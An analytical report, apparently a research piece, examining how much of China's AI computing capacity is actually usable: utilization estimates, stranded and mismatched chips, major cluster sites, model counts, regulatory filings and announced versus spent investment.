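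Some of the space is empty simply because it is new. 科技四少 reports that the data center company Sinnet opened 26,000 racks in 2025, its highest number in any year, and had an occupancy of about 60 percent. The national rate seems to have risen from below 60 percent in a 2024 Chinese estimate, but it varies widely by region. CAICT found only seven provinces above 75 percent, according to UDN's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%*.

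The government may already have the data for a better figure. Gao Wen, director of the Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said in July 2026 that 70 percent of the country's computing resources were in a real-time database that can show how each center is running, according to ITHome's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年* gives a share of just over 60 percent for August. Either would be a far larger sample than those behind the estimates below. But Xie chose to announce a national rate for racks.

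### Estimates of 20 to 30 percent

The range of 20 to 30 percent comes from a July 2025 Reuters report, which Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* summarizes. Builders had counted on orders from government agencies and state companies, and when too few arrived, many data centers stood idle or ran at 20 to 30 percent load. 心智观察所 attributes the range to Reuters' sources and applies it only to some data centers. "Load" could refer to electricity, servers or chips. The range is believable for remote centers with few customers, but it is not an average.

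Inspur's AI research institute calculated that China's AI computing centers use, on average nationwide, about 30 percent of their computing power. 赛格大道 and 心智观察所 both quote this estimate without describing the sample or defining use. The estimate is more credible because Inspur sells AI servers and has little obvious reason to exaggerate how many stand idle. But there is no way to tell whether the institute measured many centers or extrapolated from a few.

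Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud also arrived at 30 percent, and in this case the method is known. 科技四少 reports that at an industry conference in Shanghai in 2026, Zhang multiplied the chips' rated speed by an efficiency factor and a load factor. The efficiency factor reflects how fast the chips run and averages 0.6 in China. The load factor reflects how fully customers occupy them and averages 0.5, so the product of the two factors is 0.3.

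In Zhang's formula, half of the computing capacity is idle, and another 20 percent of the total is lost because working chips fall short of their rated speed, as all chips do. 科技四少 counts both losses as idleness when it concludes that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing power goes on idle capacity. The formula's efficiency of 60 percent would exceed the 40 to 50 percent that CAICT considers good for training, though Zhang may have measured efficiency against an easier standard.

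The commentary also treats Zhang, Inspur and the card-hour figure of 36.8 percent as independent sources that confirm one another, which they would do only if they measured the same thing. If 36.8 percent is the share of chip time in use, applying Zhang's efficiency factor would reduce it to 22 percent (own calculation).

*让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (Guo, 2026), a commentary in Yicai, gives separate figures for racks and servers and for large and small centers, which are more useful than an average. Clusters of 10,000 chips or more generally fill over 70 percent of their racks, but their servers are only 25 to 40 percent used. Among centers with thousands of chips, the best reach 60 to 85 percent, while most state-owned and western ones manage 25 to 45 percent. Guo gives no source for the individual ranges, so they are at best informed estimates.

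If the range for the largest clusters is right, low use isn't confined to small local centers. This seems to contradict Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who, according to 赛格大道, told investors that hardly a card in Alibaba Cloud's servers was idle. 科技四少 likewise puts use on the leading platforms at 90 to 95 percent. The claims are compatible if Wu meant that nearly every card had a customer or job assigned, and Guo's range describes how busy the servers are. They may also describe different clusters, since state telecom companies own many of the large ones.

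### Card-hours and the chips they cover

The best evidence on use comes from figures that give both how much chip time was available and how much was used. Zhang Shuai of the technology outlet TMTPost published such a figure in November 2024, and ChinaTalk translated it in an article on China's simultaneous glut and shortage of computing power. In the first half of 2024, China's AI computing centers had 1.7 billion card-hours available, of which 560 million were used. TMTPost gives the utilization rate as 32 percent, although the rounded numbers come to 33.

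For 2025, the figures are 3.8 billion card-hours available and 1.4 billion used, or 36.8 percent. 赛格大道 and 科技四少 both attribute them to CAICT, but neither names the publication. CAICT's remarks on uneven use, especially at local state-led centers, are at least consistent with the figures.

Since then, writers have presented 36.8 percent as a national rate. Guo wrote in October 2026 that it was the actual utilization rate of the whole country's AI computing power and that more than 60 percent of that power was idle. Two weeks later, *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026), in the state newspaper Economic Daily, repeated the claim in almost the same words. Neither article mentions card-hours, so readers can't see how little of the country the figure covers.

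A chip that is available all year supplies 8,760 card-hours, so 3.8 billion card-hours correspond to about 434,000 chips (own calculation). China has several million. Zakaria's chip count includes 1.5 million Nvidia H20 chips and 1.25 million of Huawei's two main models, and 434,000 is 16 percent of those two groups. By the end of 2025, China had 42 clusters with at least 10,000 chips each, or at least 420,000 in total. 3.8 billion card-hours could barely cover these clusters, let alone the country's other centers.

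Sales figures give the same impression. Chinese customers bought more than 2.7 million accelerator cards in 2024, according to IDC data that CAICT quotes, though many may have been small cards for inference. UDN's *靠智能算力趕超！報告稱大陸算力規模位世界第二 全球佔比兩成* cites a server industry report that puts 2025 sales at 761,000 AI servers. Even at two chips per server, that is over 1.5 million chips in one year.

The figure of 434,000 holds only if the chips were available around the clock. If centers offered them for only half of the year, the number doubles to 868,000, still less than a third of the H20 and Huawei chips in Zakaria's count. If the 434,000 chips were as fast as Nvidia's A100, they would amount to 135 EFLOPS, or 17 percent of the official total for June 2025 (own calculation). The share would be higher if the chips were faster, but centers that struggle to find customers are unlikely to have the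 best chips.

The covered centers also seem to be mostly older ones. TMTPost's 1.7 billion card-hours for the first half of 2024 correspond to about 389,000 chips. If both figures belong to the same series, the number of chips it covers grew by only 11 percent up to 2025, while IDC's estimates of national capacity rose by 89 percent between 2024 and 2025 (own calculations). That would mean most of the new capacity went to centers outside the series.

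Much of it probably went to internet companies, which spent 170 billion yuan on AI servers in 2025, or 67 percent of the whole market, according to UDN. The *Economic Daily* article that presents 36.8 percent as the national utilization rate also says the leading internet companies' own clusters are running at full capacity, and the two claims can hardly both be true. If internet companies used just 60 percent of what they bought and every other buyer used nothing, the utilization rate for that year's servers would already be 40 percent by value (own calculation). One year's purchases only roughly represent all the chips in the country, but 60 percent is far enough below full capacity to leave plenty of room for error.

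So 36.8 percent probably fairly describes a group of centers that offer computing power to outside users, including many of the weak local ones. It doesn't apply to the figures of 1,590 or 2,592 EFLOPS.

### How much idle time is normal

Even for these centers, the unused 63 percent is not all waste. Operators keep spare chips because some will fail, newly installed servers need weeks of testing, and chips sit idle between training jobs. For inference, operators need enough chips for the busiest hour. If evening requests reach twice the daily average, a service with just enough chips for that peak will use 50 percent of them on average. CAICT notes that centers can fill the quiet hours with training, but only if they have suitable jobs waiting and chips that can handle both training and inference.

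TMTPost gives 40 to 60 percent as a reasonable rate of use for public clouds, which rent computing power to anyone, and 25 to 40 percent for clouds that serve governments. It puts the rate for equipment that an organization keeps for itself at generally no more than 5 percent. These figures appear alongside a proposal by Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud to provide more of China's computing power through clouds. Both companies would profit from that, so the contrast with private equipment may be exaggerated. It also doesn't fit the internet companies' private clusters, which are busy.

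Low readings also appear in American data. Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud costs, examined tens of thousands of customers' clusters on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds and found that their GPUs were 5 percent busy on average, according to TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'*. One of the better customers reached 49 percent on Nvidia's H200 chips and 30 percent on H100s. Cast AI has an interest in finding waste, and its sample leaves out the giant clusters on which American laboratories train their models. But the result shows that commercial utilization can be far higher than chip utilization, since the cloud companies had rented out these chips and were being paid for them.

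Guo's comparison with the United States is flawed because it sets China's 36.8 percent against an expected vacancy rate of only 1 percent in North American data centers. Vacancy is the share of space without a tenant, so a data center can have zero vacancy while its tenants' chips are almost idle. The closest Chinese equivalent would be the 28.6 percent of racks that are empty, but the match is loose because a tenant can rent a rack and leave it empty.

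How much of the unused time counts as waste depends on what "used" means in the card-hour figures. If it means the chips were working, the public-cloud range of 40 to 60 percent is a fair standard. By that standard, centers with 3.8 billion card-hours should have used 1.52 to 2.28 billion. They used 1.4 billion, so the shortfall is 0.12 to 0.88 billion, or 5 to 37 percent of the 2.4 billion unused card-hours. If "used" means customers had rented the chips, a well-run center should have a much higher rate. Measured against the 90 percent that 科技四少 reports for leading platforms, the shortfall is about 2 billion card-hours, or 84 percent of the unused time (own calculations).

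## Why some chips cannot be used for frontier work

China can have idle chips and a chip shortage at once because the companies that need more computing power often can't use the idle chips. A developer training a large model wants tens of thousands of fast chips in one place, and a city with 1,000 older chips to rent out can't supply them. "Surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, told an industry conference in November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026).

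Chinese chips are also in short supply. 赛格大道 puts demand for them at more than 4.2 million, while SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, can make about 2.6 million a year. Chipmakers agree, though they have an interest in saying so. 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, quotes a senior vice president of Moore Threads comparing the demand to that for cement in a railway boom. Some space may therefore be empty because chips are scarce. 赛格大道 mentions a new hall in western China for 100,000 domestic chips with less than 20 percent of its racks filled, which may be waiting for deliveries.

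Stranded chips are those that a buyer already owns but cannot use for the work in demand because of their type, location, network or software.

### Small sites and "fake" clusters

The chips in a training run combine their results after every step, many thousands of times, so chips in different cities can't easily replace a single large cluster.

An Lin, who directs a technology research center at Alibaba Cloud, sorted China's "10,000-card clusters" into three types in the TMTPost article that ChinaTalk translated:

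- In a fake cluster (假万卡集群), a company owns 10,000 chips but keeps them in several data centers, with a few hundred or a few thousand in each.
- In a pseudo cluster (伪万卡集群), the chips are in one data center, but the operator divides them among several models.
- In a true cluster (真万卡集群), more than 10,000 chips in one data center can all train a single model at the same time.

Alibaba Cloud sells access to large clusters, so it has a commercial interest in these labels. They are still useful, because capacity totals count pseudo clusters and true ones the same way. A pseudo cluster isn't necessarily wasteful, since several customers may need 2,000 chips each. It counts as a loss only if it was meant to train one very large model, and even then the operator may be able to combine the chips into one cluster if the network is good enough.

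CAICT distinguishes 10,000-card clusters from small centers by the stage of work each suits. Pre-training, in which a model first learns from trillions of words, takes 90 to 99 percent of the computing used in training, and for large models it requires a 10,000-card cluster. Fine-tuning, which adapts a pre-trained model to a task or industry, needs far less computing, so a center of around 100 PFLOPS is often enough.

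According to figures cited by CAICT, OpenAI pre-trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100 chips in 100 days. A 100-PFLOPS center is rated at the speed of about 320 A100s, so the same run would take it 21 years (own calculation). But CAICT also estimates that 90 percent of training jobs are fine-tuning, and some small centers are in demand. The one in Hangzhou has served more than 500 local companies and universities. Chips scattered across small sites therefore cannot be used for frontier training, but they keep much of their value for other work.

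### Mixed chips, weak networks and unfinished software

Many centers bought different chips at different times. Zheng pointed out that chip models differ in speed, software, connections and the work they suit, so customers can't freely swap one for another. Suppose a center has 500 H100s and 500 A100s and gives each chip an equal share of a training job. The H100s finish early and wait for the A100s, so all 1,000 chips work at the A100's pace and deliver 315 H100e out of a nominal 658 (own calculation). Engineers can recover some of the loss by dividing the work unevenly, but this is much harder when the chips come from different manufacturers and need different software.

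Weak networks have a similar effect. If chips calculate for one second and then exchange results for a tenth of a second, they spend 91 percent of their time calculating. With a network one-tenth as fast, the exchange takes a full second and the share falls to 50 percent (own calculation, assuming that the chips can't calculate while they exchange data). CAICT reports that well-connected clusters can keep more than 90 percent of their chips' combined speed as they grow. Many early buyers lacked the skills to achieve this. One expert told TMTPost that speculators "stuffed" hardware "into a random data center" without making the systems stable.

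Software problems can leave chips unused even in a well-built data center. Most developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and have to adapt their models before they can run them on a Chinese chip. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. 心智观察所 argues that most Chinese chips can run the models, but that getting them to do so takes too much of engineers' time.

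Software can greatly affect how much a chip produces. In an example from CAICT, engineers at China Telecom tuned DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model for a cluster of Huawei Ascend chips and raised each chip's output by a factor of 2.5 to 4.3. Before the tuning, the cluster produced only 23 to 40 percent of what the same hardware could do (own calculation).

Older buildings mainly explain empty racks rather than idle chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that many of these buildings are physically unsuitable for AI servers and expensive to convert, according to The Korea Times. A server with eight H100s needs as much power as four of the standard racks used in Chinese statistics. One of Nvidia's racks with 72 Blackwell chips needs liquid cooling and roughly 120 kilowatts, as much power as 48 standard racks, so a city can have thousands of vacant racks but nowhere to install one.

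Delay caused by distance from users is probably the weakest of the usual explanations. CAICT puts the typical limit on delay at 50 milliseconds for text chat and 200 for image generation. A signal takes only about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometers through optical fiber and back (own calculation), though equipment along the way adds some delay. Finding customers is a bigger problem for remote centers. Zheng said that places with cheap power lack customers, who are in areas short of power. Many centers also planned for a boom in training that faded in 2024, when most of the companies developing their own large models gave up.

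### Why equal H100e totals can differ in use

Even a perfectly run center is limited by what its chips can do. H100e measures only rated speed, so two centers with the same total can have very different equipment. The table compares four chips using manufacturers' ratings. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives the 910C's H100e value, and the last two columns were calculated for this report.

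| Chip | H100e | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link to other chips (TB/s) | Chips needed to match 10,000 H100s in training | Most tokens per second for one request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 67,000 | 125 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 13,000 | 100 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 3.35 | 0.9 | 10,000 | 105 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 4,000 | 250 |

Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read from its own memory, measured here in terabytes per second. It matters most for inference, because a chip has to read the model's parameters again for every token it generates. The last column assumes a model with 32 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each, or 32 gigabytes. The H20 can read the whole model 125 times a second and the H100 105 times, although the H100 calculates almost seven times as fast.

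The H20 is therefore weak for training and strong for inference. Its advantage shrinks when it processes many requests together, because it then reads the parameters once for all of them and calculation speed becomes the limit. The advantage also shrinks with long prompts, which need a lot of calculation. But for generating text, an H20 is worth far more than the 0.15 H100e it counts as.

Number formats make the comparison less favorable to China. The B200 runs twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. The H100 can't gain speed this way, so a B200 is worth five H100s rather than 2.5 for work that tolerates such low precision. The 910C can calculate with 8-bit whole numbers but lacks FP8, the 8-bit format that developers use for training. If a 910C has to train a model in FP16 while an H100 uses FP8 at twice its FP16 speed, the 910C is worth only 0.38 of an H100 (own calculation).

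Huawei's newer Ascend 950 fixes this problem but has a lower H100e rating than the 910C. According to 杨, a system of 1,024 of these chips reaches 1 EFLOPS in FP8 and 2 EFLOPS in a 4-bit format. That makes each chip equal to 0.49 H100e, even though it can train about 30 percent faster in FP8 than the 910C can in FP16 (own calculation).

Limits on network bandwidth, the speed of the links between chips, make it better to have fewer, stronger chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out that eight B200s can read a combined 64 TB/s from their own memory but exchange only 14.4 TB/s with one another. A developer who needs 67,000 H20s instead of 4,000 B200s has to coordinate about 17 times as many chips. If every chip is equally likely to fail, the H20 cluster will also have about 17 times as many failures.

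ChinaTalk illustrates these differences with two imaginary countries that have 2 million H100e each. Nvidiana has about 1.55 million chips, and the best are together in a few large data centers. Huaweiopolis has around 7 million, mostly weak. ChinaTalk concludes that only Nvidiana can train the next generation of frontier models.

That conclusion is plausible for training, but the chips' ratings suggest the article is wrong to claim that Huaweiopolis would waste much of its speed in inference waiting for memory. Per H100e, the 910C has 4.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, the H20 about 27, and the B200 3.2 (own calculation). Huaweiopolis would probably have more total memory bandwidth than Nvidiana, though it would need much more electricity and many more connections to use it.

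ChinaTalk also rates the 910C slightly below the H20 for training. On paper the 910C is five times as fast, so its software and network would have to waste at least four-fifths of that speed. This seems unlikely in a well-run cluster but could happen in a badly run one.

### Bad purchases and unavailable chips

China loses usable AI capacity in two ways that commentators often conflate. Local buyers have wasted chips by putting them in the wrong place or buying them without having customers. The chips China can obtain also have limits that even perfect planning would not remove.

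The most prominent criticism of local buyers is the *Study Times* commentary of 25 November 2026 on weak chips in local centers. It contrasted these centers with leading internet companies, which had bought advanced chips and kept them in full use. *Study Times* wrote that many localities had rushed to secure an "entry ticket" (入场券) to the industry. They bought chips without considering who would use them, then found that moving customers' models onto them was difficult and expensive. The commentary warned that centers without customers could burden local state-owned companies with debt and even create financial risk.

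The commentary appeared in the Central Party School's newspaper, so the problem is hard to dismiss as foreign exaggeration. But it gives no count of such centers or chips, so it can't show what share of the national total they make up.

An editorial in Yicai the next day counted the technology gap in AI chips and the shift in demand from training to inference as normal risks of a young industry. Private builders allow for these risks, for example by writing off equipment faster, but local-government companies borrowed as if a computing center would bring in steady income like a toll road. The editorial mainly blamed the distorted incentives of local governments, though it gave no figures to show that they mattered most.

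Some losses would remain even if every chip in China could be moved to the best possible site. Moving the chips could combine fake clusters into real ones, sort mixed chips by type and put inference centers where there are customers. But an H20 would still equal only 0.15 H100e, and a 910C would still lack FP8. All 650,000 910Cs in Zakaria's count would come to about 494,000 H100e, which 200,000 B200s could match (own calculation).

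The planner couldn't easily order better chips either. SemiAnalysis found that Huawei had made most of its 910B and 910C chips with silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and relied on foreign memory. Export controls now restrict access to both. Epoch AI expects the supply of advanced memory to remain Huawei's main constraint until about 2028, and the performance of each chip to matter more from then on.

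In practice the two losses overlap. A city that bought 1,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024 could not legally buy H100s. National policy also steered buyers toward Huawei. TMTPost reported that the government's planning commission had stopped approving energy quotas for new data centers, with possible exceptions for those that used Huawei chips in one of eight designated hubs. Local officials are therefore only partly to blame for buying mid-range chips, but more clearly to blame for buying them without checking whether anyone wanted to use them.

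### China's largest sites

Despite local waste, China also has large clusters of domestic chips. MIIT counts 52 sites with more than 10,000 cards each, or at least 520,000 cards in total. The count doesn't show how many of these are true clusters in An Lin's sense, but Epoch AI has examined some of the biggest sites using satellite images.

Epoch identifies a site's cooling equipment, estimates how much heat it can remove and works out how much power the machines inside use. It then estimates the number of chips from their power use and availability.

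| Site | H100e | Power for computing equipment (MW) | H100e per MW | Projected H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 | 170 | 476 | 141,000 in early 2028 |
| VNET Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 123,000 | 221 | 557 | 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,112,000 | 946 | 1,175 | 1,824,000 in early 2027 |

The estimates come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Colossus 2* (all 2026); the H100e per megawatt figures are this report's calculations. Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, according to Xataka. The data center company VNET owns the Ulanqab site, and Epoch's view that ByteDance owns and uses the chips there is speculative. If those chips are all 910Cs, there are about 162,000 of them by this report's calculation.

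Satellites can't show what is in the racks. For Horinger, Epoch assumed that about 76 percent of the space was full, based on the reported rack occupancy for the surrounding district. Xataka reports a 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators at the site, which gives the estimate some support. It is unclear whether Horinger's chips form one cluster, because its three working buildings are in two separate zones.

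Both sites are nevertheless far larger than anything CAICT considers necessary for pre-training. Ulanqab is also somewhat larger than Colossus 1 in Tennessee was in September 2024, when Epoch AI ranked Colossus 1 as the world's largest AI data center, with about 100,000 H100e. Ulanqab reached its present size about 15 months later, in December 2025.

The frontier had advanced by 2026. Colossus 2, the largest American site, has almost 14 times Horinger's computing power and nine times Ulanqab's. Horinger uses 18 percent as much electricity as Colossus 2 but provides only 7 percent as much computing power because its chips are less efficient, and better local planning would not change that.

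A 10,000-card cluster is also small for frontier work. With 910Cs, it would have 7,600 H100e, about as much as the 25,000 A100s that trained GPT-4. CAICT reports that the computing needed for leading models grows 4.1-fold a year. If that pace held for three years after GPT-4's release in 2023, a frontier run in 2026 would need 69 times as much computing as GPT-4 did. That run would take about 49 days on Colossus 2, 15 months at Ulanqab and 22 months at Horinger (own calculations, assuming each site works as one cluster and is as efficient as GPT-4's). The Chinese sites can train very good models, but they would struggle to keep pace with the largest American runs.

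### Training on domestic chips

Chinese companies have already trained large models without Nvidia chips. CAICT reports that China Telecom developed a trillion-parameter model on a domestic 10,000-card cluster in Shanghai. China Mobile also used domestic chips to train a 200-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, so China Mobile's run needed roughly 18 trillion trillion calculations if the model used all its parameters for every token. At an MFU of 40 percent, that would take 10,000 Ascend 910Bs more than five months and 10,000 H100s less than two (own calculation).

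More recent projects are bigger. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. A cluster of that size is believable, since Ulanqab alone seems to have three times as many chips. In July 2026, the AI developer Zhipu reportedly began using part of a one-gigawatt data center, equipped only with Chinese chips, to develop its GLM models. Etnet reported that Zhipu already had several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, but didn't report how much of the new site was working.

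The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much computing these runs needed, because many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. A trillion-parameter model that uses 30 billion per token would need less than a sixth as much computing as China Mobile's smaller model for the same amount of text (own calculation).

DeepSeek's plans suggest that leading developers still see domestic chips mainly as a way to serve users. The company intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). They would provide about 78,000 H100e (own calculation), nearly as much as Horinger has now. DeepSeek wants them for inference and currently has no plans to train on them.

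## Model counts and investment totals

Very few Chinese companies train models that need the largest clusters, so the number of Chinese models, which is counted in the hundreds or thousands, has almost no bearing on how much computing China can use. Investment, at around 4 trillion yuan for the five years to 2030, matters more, but much of that money is only planned, and a good part of it will not be spent on chips.

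### What 1,509 models means

The best-known model count comes from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) reports that China had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models, or 40 percent. This is a running total of releases, so it includes any models that developers have since dropped.

It is unclear how the count treats different versions of a model. Developers usually release a model in several sizes and replace the whole family every few months. If a company releases three generations in six sizes, each as a raw model and as a chatbot, the count could rise by as little as one or as much as 36.

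The supposed world total of 3,755 models must leave out nearly all fine-tuned copies. By late 2025, according to Gu, developers had made more than 170,000 derivative models from Alibaba's Qwen alone, 45 times that total. It's harder to tell whether the count includes models adapted to one industry, such as law or medicine, because some are new models and others are Qwen or DeepSeek with extra training on a company's documents.

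### What companies file with the regulator

The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办), keeps a count with clearer rules. Companies must complete its procedures before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. A service with its own model needs a national filing (备案), while an app that calls a model already on file needs only a registration (登记) with the local office.

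The regulator's latest totals are in 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Earlier totals are in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

| Date | Filed services | Registered apps | Reported by |
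|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| End of June 2026 | 988 | 598 | 第一财经 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | ABC Color |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 国家网信办 |

Filings rose by 66 percent in ten months, and registrations more than doubled. As ABC Color points out, neither figure is a count of the models developed or the companies in the industry. The procedure covers safety, data protection and content, including a duty to respect "core socialist values". A filing is therefore evidence that a service met these rules, which a weak chatbot can also do.

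Global Times reports 259 filed models in Beijing by 23 July 2026 and 169 in Shanghai by the end of June. The two cities account for about 43 percent of the national total for mid-2026 (own calculation; the dates differ slightly). Beijing's list, which also includes 195 registered products, covers general-purpose models, industry models and small models that run on phones.

Separate versions of the same model probably inflate the number of filings less than they inflate the 1,509 figure. The regulator's notice for September and October lists one service whose filing details changed, which suggests that a company can update an existing entry. Fine-tuned models probably do add filings, because a company that downloads an open model, trains it a little further and runs it on its own servers isn't calling someone else's filed service. Companies don't have to file models that they use only internally.

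The number of models released and the number of services filed measure different things. China had reportedly released 1,509 models by July 2025, but only 748 services had completed a filing even by the end of that year. Adding registered apps to the filings would count some models more than once, because registered apps by definition use models that other companies have filed.

### Abandoned models and the computing they used

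ChinaTalk relays figures from the TMTPost article cited earlier on the 188 models that had official approval by October 2024. Over 30 percent had made no further progress since approval, nearly 50 percent of the developers had moved on to building applications, and only about 10 percent were still training models. That would be roughly 56 stalled models and 19 active ones.

ChinaTalk's editors warn that TMTPost gave no source for these numbers. The total of 188 is plausible, since MLex's figures imply 302 filings by the end of 2024 (own calculation), but the percentages could come from anything between a careful survey and one insider's impression. The categories are also loose. A model with "no further progress" may still be in use, since a hospital's model that answers patients' questions may be useful for years without more training. Still, the breakdown is consistent with the general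 retreat from training in 2024.

How much computing the stalled models wasted depends on how their developers made them. The table shows our calculations for three possibilities, each applied to all 56 models. They assume six calculations per parameter for each token and Nvidia A100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak computing speed (MFU). The last column compares each result with the 560 million card-hours that customers used in China's AI computing centers in the first half of 2024.

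| If each stalled model was... | A100-hours per model | A100-hours for 56 models | Share of card-hours used in half a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| a 10-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 1 billion tokens | 134 | 7,500 | 0.001% |
| a 10-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 1 trillion tokens | 134,000 | 7.5 million | 1.3% |
| a 70-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 2 trillion tokens | 1.9 million | 105 million | 19% |

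For comparison, GPT-4's pre-training took about 60 million A100-hours. If the 56 stalled models were all small, training them took an eighth of that in total. Even if they were all large, which is very unlikely, they used less than twice as much compute as GPT-4's pre-training, spread over about two years. Failed runs and experiments could multiply these numbers several times, but the totals would still be modest for a country that had hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

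When a company gives up on a model, it loses the chip time it has already used, but the chips are free for other work. Stalled models therefore inflate the model count without reducing China's current computing capacity.

The rush to train models wasted money on hardware. ChinaTalk reports that in August 2023 a planner at a leading technology company said the company had bought A100s, H100s and their Chinese-market versions at 1.5 to 2 times Nvidia's official prices. At those prices, a billion yuan buys only half to two-thirds as many chips as it would at official prices. An investment total would include the whole billion, but the EFLOPS total would include only the chips it bought.

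### A stricter count of models

Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, which a model can enter by, for example, setting a record on a recognized test, attracting many users or costing a lot to train. The bank MUFG reproduces Epoch's numbers for language models in 2025 in a set of charts. The United States had 104, China 62, South Korea 9, the rest of Europe 6 and the United Kingdom 2. (The chart's heading gives the period as 2024–25.)

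China's share of these models is 34 percent, not far below its 40 percent share of the 3,755. The conference's figure therefore doesn't greatly exaggerate China's position relative to other countries, though it overstates the number of serious models many times over. China's share is lower among the most compute-intensive language models of recent years. MUFG notes that American developers made about 70 percent of them, which leaves about 30 percent for China and all other countries combined.

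Even 62 models come from far fewer developers, and only some of those are near the frontier. In a July 2026 briefing covered by 金融界's *国家发改委：十五五算力网将新增直接投资4万亿，人工智能相关行业保持30%以上的高增长* (2026), the planning commission named DeepSeek and Moonshot as companies that had released open models with a trillion or more parameters. 赛格大道 adds Zhipu, whose GLM-5 series came out in 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance, which have been among the leaders since at least 2024, bring the number of near-frontier developers to about five. China's position in advanced AI depends far more on how much computing these five can get than on whether the regulator's list has 1,000 entries or 2,000.

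### Planned money and spent money

Investment totals mix money that governments and companies have announced, committed in contracts or spent. Projects often shrink or are cancelled before all the announced money is spent.

Frank Chen (2026) reports in *Backlash vs boom* that the authorities in Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, announced a plan in July 2026 to invest 100 billion yuan in a data and computing park on a barren island by 2030. That is more than three and a half times the 27.5 billion yuan that journalists at Caijing magazine found in local tenders for AI computing centers nationwide in most of 2024. A tender is firmer than an announcement because it asks companies to bid on specified work, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for it. 赛格大道 mentions a company at a computing center in Guangzhou that stopped all work in early 2026 because its shareholders' promised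 capital had never arrived.

Equipment sales are the best evidence of spending. UDN puts internet companies' purchases of AI servers in 2025 at 170 billion yuan, or 67 percent of the market. This implies that all Chinese buyers spent about 254 billion yuan (own calculation). The total covers only one year and omits buildings, but it counts money spent on machines that sellers supplied.

The figure of 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in the computing network from 2026 to 2030 is an estimate from unnamed institutions. *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (刘, 2026) reports that Jiang Yi, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's planning agency, attributed it to "relevant institutions" at the July briefing. For the power grid and underground pipes, by contrast, Jiang gave amounts that China plans to invest (拟投资), about 5 trillion yuan each.

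Jiang said that companies do most of the investing in computing and presented the 4 trillion as an opportunity for private investors, so it is not a government budget either. Companies' spending plans make the figure believable. 赛格大道 puts spending in 2026 at over 200 billion yuan for Alibaba, 180 billion for Tencent and at least 300 billion for ByteDance. At that rate, the three would spend 3.4 trillion over five years (own calculation), although some of it would go abroad or to things other than AI.

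To reach 4 trillion yuan, China needs to invest an average of 800 billion a year. If two-thirds went to servers and networks, annual spending on them would be 533 billion, about twice what buyers spent on AI servers in 2025 (own calculation). The estimate depends on companies being able to buy far more chips than they do now, and chip supply is the constraint that spending has so far eased least.

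### Why the two five-year totals overlap

MIIT's *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* sets a target of 3.8 trillion yuan for cumulative investment in information infrastructure between 2026 and 2030. It would be wrong, for two reasons, to add this to the NDRC's 4 trillion yuan and report that China will invest 7.8 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure.

Much of MIIT's total isn't for AI. 每日经济新闻's *工信部：到2030年信息基础设施累计投资3.8万亿元 智能算力规模达9800EFLOPS* (2026) lists other indicators from the plan, including 50 5G base stations for every 10,000 people and 5G use by 95 percent of subscribers. Information infrastructure includes the telecom networks needed to meet such targets. The plan's headline indicators don't include a separate amount for computing.

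The computing part of MIIT's total also overlaps with the NDRC's. If a state telecom company builds a 10-billion-yuan AI center in 2027, it belongs in both. The telecom networks probably belong only in MIIT's, because the NDRC treats computing and next-generation communications as separate items among the six "networks" it wants to build. (The others are water, power, underground pipes and logistics.)

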